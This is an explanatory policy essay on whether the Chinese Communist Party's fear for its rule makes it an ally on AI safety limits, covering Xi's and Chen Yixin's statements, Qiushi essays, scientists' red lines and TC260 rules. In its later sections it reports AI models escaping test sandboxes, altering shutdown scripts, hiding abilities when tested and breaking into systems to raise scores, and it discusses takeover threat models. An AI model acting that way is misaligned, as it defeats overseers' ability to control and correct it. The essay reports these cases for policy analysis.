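# Does the Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own rule make it an ally on AI safety limits?

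## Why a party that fears losing power might want limits on AI

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China alone since 1949. China is the only country besides the United States whose companies work near the front of AI research, so an international agreement to restrain the most powerful AI systems would achieve little without the Party's consent. Some Western scientists expect the Party to consent because rulers who want to keep power would not want a machine that could take it from them. Others expect the Party's desire to keep power to lead to censorship, surveillance and a race for powerful AI.

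Regime security means the Party's hold on power. Chinese official texts call it "political security" and rank it first among the kinds of national security. Loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese) is the danger that might lead the Party to negotiate limits on AI. It means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or correct. People who worry about this mostly have two future technologies in mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

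"Limits" covers rules that vary widely in strength, so a government can sincerely favour mandatory testing and still refuse to discuss a slowdown. The weakest rules require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Red lines forbid certain capabilities outright. An agreed slowdown would hold back development of the most capable models in general, and a ban on superintelligence would rule out the end point of that development.

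The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security", so a text on "AI anquan" may concern accidents, hacking or political stability. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI anquan. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, urged caution. Ten of the signatories had contributed to a national standard on AI anquan whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". The companies may well have meant both safety and political security.

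### The four premises

Spelled out, the case for the Party as an ally has four premises:

1. The Party puts keeping power first.
2. AI outside human control would threaten that power.
3. The Party's leaders believe this could happen soon enough to act on.
4. They prefer limits that also bind China to the alternatives, which are tighter political control and getting powerful AI first.

The first two points are easy to accept. When Jack Ma's financial company Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators blocked its stock-market listing and forced it to restructure. *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (The Diplomat, 2024) offers this episode as a guide to how the Party may treat AI. And if nobody controls an AI system, the Party does not control it either.

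Premises 1 and 2 alone don't imply any policy. Leaders could accept that a runaway superintelligence would destroy them but not expect one until the 2060s. Limits would then mean giving up growth now to meet a danger that their successors could handle. Other leaders might expect it in five years and decide that the safest course is to build it first, under Party supervision. Neither group would want a treaty. The argument needs leaders who think that the danger is near and that shared restraint is the best answer to it.

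Western specialists are unsure whether China's leaders think AGI is near. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge the evidence without assuming AGI is coming. China's broadest AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). But in leaked remarks to investors from May 2026, the founder of DeepSeek committed his company to pursuing AGI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, that weakens the argument that the Party is an ally, because a human-level system looks useful to the Party and only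 a far more capable one looks like a threat to its rule.

### Tegmark, Bengio and Hinton

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, makes the argument most bluntly. At a technology conference, he said of the Chinese government, "They like their power," and asked why it would let a Chinese company build AGI and lose control (Web Summit, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*). He has also said that Beijing would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist (CNBC, *China's AI balancing act*, 2024).

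In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his fullest written version of the argument, Tegmark attacks the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would deny rivals advanced chips and develop AI fast enough to stay ahead. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and he expects uncontrolled AGI to overthrow the American government along with every other human centre of power.

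His proposed remedy requires little trust between countries, because each would adopt binding safety standards for its own benefit, as countries did for medicines and aircraft. Developers could sell "tool AI", which people can control, but would have to hold back AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. The United States and China would then have reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

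This does not fully match the remark to CNBC, because China also has to consider the United States. If an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, the Party would fall with everybody else, however careful China had been. The Party therefore gains little safety if China alone refrains from building superintelligence. On Tegmark's reasoning, the Party should want both countries to refrain, so its interest in limits depends on what Americans do.

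Tegmark also repeats a story from Elon Musk, who told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up governing China instead of the Party. According to Tegmark, Musk got a strong reaction, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The sequence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Chinese regulators were already collecting details of companies' algorithms before Musk's visit. The South China Morning Post dated the visit to the end of May 2023, and The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reported that the collection began in 2022. Musk, whose company Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, also admitted to "some vested interests in China".

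Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is more guarded. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* argues that a rogue superintelligence would threaten every country. He sees two conditions for a treaty: a common interest, which requires governments to understand the risk, and a way to verify compliance. Verification is hard because software is easy to alter and hide. His best hope is the chips, which few companies can make and which might be built to run only approved code. He adds that the argument could fail because leaders may fear a rival's supremacy more than losing control of AI. Centuries of war have made the danger from rivals familiar, while loss of control still sounds speculative.

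In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that every country wants to prevent an AI takeover and that any country that found a way to do so would gladly share it (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). That October, he told the comedian Jon Stewart that a member of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, had understood the takeover risk very well, better than American politicians do (interview transcribed by The Singju Post).

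In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton foresaw countries trading methods for making AI that does not want to take over, while each keeps to itself whatever makes AI smarter. They could do that while racing at full speed, so he expects something narrower than the limits many people cite him to support on these grounds. He saw no chance of stopping AI development and rejected the analogy with nuclear disarmament. He said that AI has too many good uses and that no state will open its servers to foreign inspectors. His testimony supports the second premise and, on the word of one Politburo member, part of the third, but it does not support the fourth.

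### Fear of people with AI

The first rival argument accepts that the Party cares about its power above all, but concludes that this does not make it an ally on AI safety limits. The Party is used to threats from people, such as dissidents, separatists, overly powerful businessmen and hostile governments. A chatbot that speaks freely about Taiwan helps these people today. Test questions published as a supplement to the Chinese standard, which Colville examined, treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Singer, who was hopeful about the companies' pledge, told The Star that Chinese rules focus on information control and data protection, while California's new law requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control.

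AI also helps the police. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that authoritarian rule has always depended on many human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. The paper cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. On this view, AI strengthens the Party's hold on power, so a party that puts its own rule first will want more AI.

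The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the party could still want limits. For surveillance, it needs systems it can control, which fit Tegmark's definition of tool AI and would remain legal under his scheme. A government that wanted total surveillance and no superintelligence could accept everything he proposes without reducing its surveillance, a point Western advocates of partnership seldom discuss at length.

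### Fear of an American lead

The second rival argument concerns the race to develop AI first. An older South China Morning Post commentary, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, argues that China has to try to win because the Americans are competing, even though winning may leave the Party with a machine it cannot control.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy institute, estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. By this he means that the Party falls or China stops being a great power. He argues that AI that automates AI research could turn a small lead into an unassailable one. He adds that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged it, and that a promise it made before gaining such an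 advantage could not bind it afterwards.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warned that if the Party saw American AI as a threat to its rule, it could cut corners on safety and build giant data centres faster than the United States can. They did not think Beijing had reached that point, but it is clearly suspicious of American motives. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

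Delaney also asks whether China would sabotage American AI projects to avoid disempowerment. He gives a 60% chance that China would delay them by at least six months if it expected disempowerment, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, the probabilities come to about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), though they are one analyst's guesses. His more useful point is that a China frightened enough to attack data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Fear of an American lead therefore pushes Beijing to bargain if it believes America will stop, and to race otherwise. The outcome depends on whether either side could check what the other was doing.

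Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would let one country neutralise another's nuclear arsenal. He told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe. If those specialists are right, both governments have less reason to race than they think.

### Secrecy and accidents

A third objection concerns the Party's competence more than its wishes. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made it in a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe". The Week's *Will China win the race to become the AI superpower?* cites them on China's AI effort, including investment of "tens of billions of dollars" a year and attempts to steal foreign technology.

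Officials who report a failure risk punishment, as do superiors who pass the report upward. Small failures therefore stay hidden until they become large, and the central government, which alone has the power to act, is the last to find out. This happened at first in China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI company that brings its province jobs and prestige could expect similar protection from local officials. The Party might sign a limit on AI in good faith and never learn that a Chinese laboratory had broken it.

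Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government testing centre's finding that one version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, against 8% for American models. These figures show weak protection against misuse by people, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model might escape control. Anthropic also competes with the companies it is assessing.

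One could reply that American laboratories also race and conceal. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Tegmark points to safety researchers who resigned from American companies complaining of neglect. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign warning that the bill would let China take the lead, according to Transformer. So racing is not unique to dictatorships. The reply is weaker on concealment, because the public knows about the worried employees and the resignations, while similar complaints in China are less likely to reach a newspaper.

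### The case for a lead, and its critics

US lawmakers are among the sceptics of partnership with China. In July 2023, Anna Edgerton reported on a conversation between Musk and Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China. Musk had described China as being on "team humanity". Gallagher placed the Party on "Team Genocidal Communism" and questioned whether China had ever played a constructive part in global institutions. According to TechSpot, he thought China was more likely to use AI against free speech and religion. Some sceptics take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. On the podcast The Trajectory, Jeremie and Edouard Harris called it dangerous to trust China on AGI and argued that slowing China down may be vital to gaining enough time to make AI safe.

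Anthropic has set out the case at greater length than any other laboratory. Its paper of May 2026 describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only months behind, and the Party uses them for repression at home and hacking abroad. Anthropic supports safety talks between American and Chinese experts, and holds that they go best when America has a large lead. It also argues that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety measures before release.

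Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He points out that Amodei earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. Electricity took decades to change armies, so Ding doubts that a new AI capability will reach the battlefield "in weeks". China is also slow to adopt technology it already has. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding sees many possible futures between democratic triumph and authoritarian triumph, and he is not convinced that a large American lead makes anyone safer.

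The timeline is the weakest part of Ding's argument. He responds to the prospect of AI that speeds up AI research with the experience of three OpenAI engineers who, for a time, spent their Fridays cleaning up bad machine-written code. His point about slow diffusion matters for national power but hardly at all for loss of control, which one system in one building might be enough to cause. His remark about chips matters more to the question of partnership. Tighter chip controls undermine the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants, and they may push China to build a chip industry that foreign governments can't control. Bengio's plan for verifying a treaty depends on there being few makers of advanced chips. Ding accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile and asks only that their supporters weigh the drawbacks.

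### What DeepSeek changed

Both camps drew encouragement from the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. R1, a reasoning model, beat several leading American systems with a fraction of the computing power. Until then, an American could assume that China was too far behind to build anything dangerous, and that its consent to limits therefore hardly mattered.

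Brundage and Werner concluded that export controls could delay a powerful Chinese AI but not prevent one, so Washington should seek a deal while continuing to compete. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's order on AI. Sacks thought the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would hamstring its own. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) says that China's leaders regained their confidence in Chinese AI just as a weak economy threatened its funding. The reaction dismayed Bengio, who said before the Paris AI summit, in remarks carried by DESIblitz, that the effort was going into who would win and too little into avoiding "something that blows up in our face".

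## What China's leaders and scientists say they fear from AI

The Party can be an ally only if its leaders believe that AI could escape human control soon enough to warrant action. Chinese officials now often talk about the risks of AI, but they may mean the AI itself, people who misuse it, or a foreign state with better AI than China's. The case for the Party as an ally depends on fear of the AI itself, because a government that mainly fears misuse can police the users, and one that mainly fears a foreign state will try to catch up.

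### Xi Jinping's speeches

About every six weeks, the Politburo holds a study session where an expert lectures and then Xi Jinping speaks. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since 2018. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The summary gives no example of such an emergency. Most of it is about chips, software, data and talent, and how China can "win superiority" in AI.

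Xi used the word "controllable" (*kekong*) in two senses that day. He wanted China to have "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning a supply that foreigners cannot cut off, and he wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. In other Chinese policy texts, the word can refer to political control. Its frequent use in official speeches is therefore poor evidence that the leaders fear AI escaping human control.

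Loss of control, *shikong*, is a more specific term. Xi raised it in January 2026 at a Politburo session on future technologies. On 17 July 2026 he applied it to AI in public, in his first speech in person at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai. He called for timely improvements to the measures that prevent loss of control and said that AI must always remain under human control. He also compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and said he wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (2026) explained that he did not mean to shackle AI's development.

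Xi also asked for safeguards against people who misuse AI. He urged countries to oppose anyone who stretches the idea of national security in AI and puts their own security above that of others, a complaint obviously aimed at American export controls.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote that she knew of no occasion before the speech when Xi spoke specifically about losing control of AI. Outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his most substantial remarks on AI, but he addressed this speech to the whole world. She is unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. Her best clue is that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. If inherent risks are flaws in a model's design, he may have begun to worry that AI will behave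 unpredictably. She also points to an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. If it reflects the Party's thinking, the Party takes human control to include preserving human judgment and power in general. The Western debate about superintelligence is about a narrower and more drastic danger.

A later article weakens Arcesati's clue. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published an explanation of Xi's remarks by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang (2026), in *Speed Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, places invented answers, data abuse and deepfakes among the inherent risks and those of everyday use. He classes harm from malicious misuse and from systems that escape control as secondary. On this reading, Xi's "inherent risks" are mostly the familiar faults of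 chatbots. One provincial scholar cannot settle what Xi meant, but if the Party had a fixed definition, its newspaper would probably have used it. Zhang does take loss of control seriously enough to want high-risk systems closely monitored, their actions recorded, and people able to step in when they fail.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, pays more attention to how prominently Xi placed AI safety in his speech. Chinese leaders used to leave the subject to the end of a speech or mention it in a list with other topics. In July Xi gave it a prominent place, and he had already spent more time on it a few days earlier at a national science conference. Lu thinks that while Chinese models lagged, Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate their applications. Now that Chinese models are close to the most advanced,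 in her view, China faces the problem itself. She also sees a commercial and diplomatic motive, because a country that wants to lead the world in AI has to show foreign customers that it shares their concerns.

If the Party's concern about AI rises with the technology's capability, it should become more interested in limits as Chinese companies build more capable systems, whatever Xi believes today. If its purpose is to reassure foreigners, it will make more speeches but add few new restrictions. Lu does not say which explanation is right, and notes that China still asks little of the companies that build the underlying models.

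Xi's support for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of losing control. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. No government can recall such a model after its release. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, notes in the same forum that these releases become more dangerous as the models become more powerful. She reads the speech as a sign that Xi is not ready to give up open releases, though she expects more testing beforehand and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

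### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for China's foreign intelligence and secret police. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content and is the main regulator of public AI services. The article is the most direct statement of the regime-security view by a senior official. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, in which Chen describes AI as a new arena for great-power rivalry and treats innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline.

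Chen then sets out six risks. In the order of the Chinese text, as excerpted in JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026), they are:

1. Political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, machine-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism at low cost. Chen calls this a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security.
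2. Cyberattacks. AI finds software flaws and turns them into weapons much faster than before, which endangers China's critical infrastructure. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
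4. Technological monopoly. Countries with a lead use export controls, blacklists, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. Disruption of social governance. Opaque algorithms and tampered data can amplify prejudice, nobody clearly answers for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
6. Warfare. Whoever has the better algorithms sees and strikes more precisely, as Chen thinks the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown.

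The list does not include loss of control. Chen comes closest when discussing the AI agents nicknamed "lobsters", open-source programs that became a craze in China in the first half of 2026 and that act on a user's computer with little supervision. Even there, he worries that someone could take over the user's device remotely. The cyberattacks he describes may run automatically from start to finish, but a country or an organisation launches them. Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction, although he published just after a week of American warnings about it. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries mostly about what AI could do to its control of politics.

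To address his fears, Chen wants stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and faster progress on AI laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants more research on chips and basic software. A country could do all of this while building the most capable models it can. Chen says more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. He presents this as a reason to guard against hostile propaganda, but does not suggest that people should use AI less.

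The article is strong evidence for the rival view that the Party's concern for its own rule leads to tighter political control. It is weaker evidence of what the Party as a whole believes, because Chen's ministry exists to catch spies and subversives, and he would be expected to write about them. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that one day after Chen's article came out, the CAC published a new version of its AI guidance, which names loss of control as a core risk. Chen's list of dangers, which the CAC had printed in its magazine, did not include loss of control.

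Chen's priorities would still matter in a negotiation, because his ministry would surely have a say in what foreigners may inspect. He already suspects foreign agencies of harvesting Chinese data with AI, so he has good reason to refuse them access to Chinese data centres. His fear of Claude Mythos is more promising for an agreement, because each government worries about what the other's models could do to its power grid. That could support a shared rule on AI for cyberattacks, provided the rule also bound China.

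### *Qiushi* on human survival

Writers in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal Arcesati had in mind, have gone further than Xi or Chen. On 24 July 2026 its website published Zhong (2026), *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?*, a commentary on an incident earlier that month. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in an environment closed off from the internet. The models broke out and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they had inferred that material from the test might be stored there. Zhong compares them to a candidate who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

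Western safety researchers would recognise Zhong's explanation. The models were pursuing a goal too single-mindedly, without malice, like the machine in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that covers the Earth in paperclips because it was told to make as many as possible. A system with enough tools can combine thousands of harmless steps into a course of action its designers never imagined. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number of people who consider the risk real.

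Zhong's conclusion is less radical. It blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and firmly rejects the idea of refusing to develop AI. But American laxity cannot explain a case from the following month, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

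The strongest warning appeared in the journal itself on 16 November 2026, under the name Qing Yuan. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Western writers use that phrase for a rapid run of improvements in which AI builds better AI. Qing is plainly describing a threat from AI itself, and the claim that signs have already appeared bears on whether the danger is close enough to act on.

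According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The journal's editors evidently didn't consider the sentence a slip, because they repeated it on their website eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shortened version of the essay.

Some readers give the essay less weight because they take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst of intelligence", so Qing may not have had self-improving AI in mind. This second doubt matters little, because a system whose goals diverge from human expectations and which threatens human survival is out of control, however it became so capable.

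The rest of the essay gives a better reason for caution. The sentence on survival ends a long paragraph on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then discusses the unequal distribution of AI, citing World Bank figures that put 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital in a few rich countries. Qing's remedies include better tools for detecting risks, emergency systems, respect for each country's choice of rules, and "red lines" that nobody may cross, though the essay does not list any. Qing also wants industry to have room to experiment, and never asks for a slowdown.

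Qing wants governments to cooperate first on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Trust between the great powers has fallen so low, Qing argues, that work on military AI and joint risk assessment has stalled. Small projects may well rebuild some of that trust, but they take years, and governments may not have that long if AI can improve itself in a rapid burst. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would presumably want to start with the most dangerous systems.

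Chinese companies talk openly about using AI to improve AI. jacquesthibs writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Qing does not mention either company.

### The scientists

Some of China's leading scientists are much more specific about what AI must never do. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023, they work out joint statements with Western colleagues. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants, among them Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

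- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Only the rule on weapons is mainly about human misuse. The others aim to restrain the AI itself, and the ban on unapproved self-improvement could restrict the sort of model that Zhipu hopes to build. These are real limits, and they would bind Chinese developers as much as American ones. But the scientists signed as individuals and did not commit any government.

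The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brought some of the same people closer to the state. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, traced its origins through dozens of interviews. Its founders were well-connected experts who had taken part in international debates on AI safety, and they launched it in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

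CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua University supplies its address and telephone number. CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues believe them but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name, and calls the body a "research network".

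CnAISDA does not test models as the British institute does, but several of its members do. They test for dangers ranging from advice on making hazardous chemicals to answers that damage China's image. The network mainly represents China abroad, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions, though they do not doubt that the experts sincerely fear catastrophe. Academics are one of the main channels through which new ideas reach China's leaders, and the researchers thought that one of Xi's speeches in early 2025 might already show the group's influence. They proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of how seriously the leaders took the subject. Xi publicly warned about losing control of AI at the same conference a year later. The scientists' ideas may have slowly reached him, but the improvement of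 Chinese models could explain his warning equally well.

The leaders also hear from experts with other priorities. In February 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. *Misuse of Artificial Intelligence by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the report that followed, is about terrorists and criminal gangs and includes a chapter on whether China and the United States could contain that danger together. A state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Leaders who accepted that ranking could still agree to keep AI away from terrorists or to test whether models can help make weapons, but they would have little reason to give up economic growth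 to slow AI development.

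## What the Chinese state requires of its AI developers

Regulations are better evidence of the Party's priorities than speeches, because they cost companies money and officials have to enforce them. The fourth premise is that China's leaders prefer limits on AI to tighter political control or a race. If so, some of that preference should show in the rules they already impose at home, which need no foreign government's agreement.

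### How a chatbot wins approval

Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public get their main obligations from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The CAC's first draft, released that April, would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, scholars proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final text was milder. In an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued for relaxing the rules.

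TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, set out the practical details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company must sample its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must also compile at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers then put at least 1,000 of those questions to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

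The company also tests when the chatbot refuses to answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in another. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so the company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse every political question.

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
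|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting separatism or extremism |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, reputation or privacy |
| Failures in sensitive uses such as medicine | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers |

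Three of the eight risks in the first group directly concern the state's authority, image and unity. The other five mix politics with ordinary policing and include terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 asks providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test questions or pass rate for these dangers, so a company can get approval without testing for them.

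In 2025 the Standardization Administration of China reissued the requirements as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. According to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard lists the same number of risks, sets the same minimum sizes for the keyword list and question bank, and is formally a recommendation. In practice companies can hardly ignore it, because the CAC decides which services may open. The CAC's specialist teams have audited companies, focusing strongly on how their models answer politically sensitive questions.

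The CAC has nonetheless become quicker to approve chatbots. It registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The Carnegie paper suggests this is partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen does far less damage to the Party than a post that millions of people share. Here, concern for regime security was a reason to relax the rules.

The Measures also leave an important gap in protection against loss of control, because they apply only to services offered to the public in China. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research does not need approval under them. This makes sense for censorship, since no outsider reads the answers, but a dangerous system might escape before its makers release it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

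### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 has also published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first edition said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. As Reuters reported in The Straits Times, the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

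TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. It also describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities after detecting a test, and models that broke into real systems to raise their test scores.

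The committee counts deceiving testers and refusing instructions among the inherent faults of models, which supports Rebecca Arcesati's guess that Xi had begun to worry about unpredictable behaviour when he spoke of "inherent" risks. But it places outright escape from human control among the secondary risks, as Zhang Hongshi did in the *People's Daily*. Both readings were partly right, and officials who speak of either "inherent" or "secondary" risks may have runaway AI in mind.

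The same framework makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that companies have no legal duty to follow this guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company's conduct (reprinted as *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!*, 2026).

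### Whether the censors' tools can serve other purposes

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) sees more promise in the Chinese system than its origins suggest. He writes that China began by regulating how AI spreads information, and in doing so built up registration, compulsory testing and technical standards that experts can revise. Regulators have since applied these tools to the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents, he thinks without dramatically slowing innovation.

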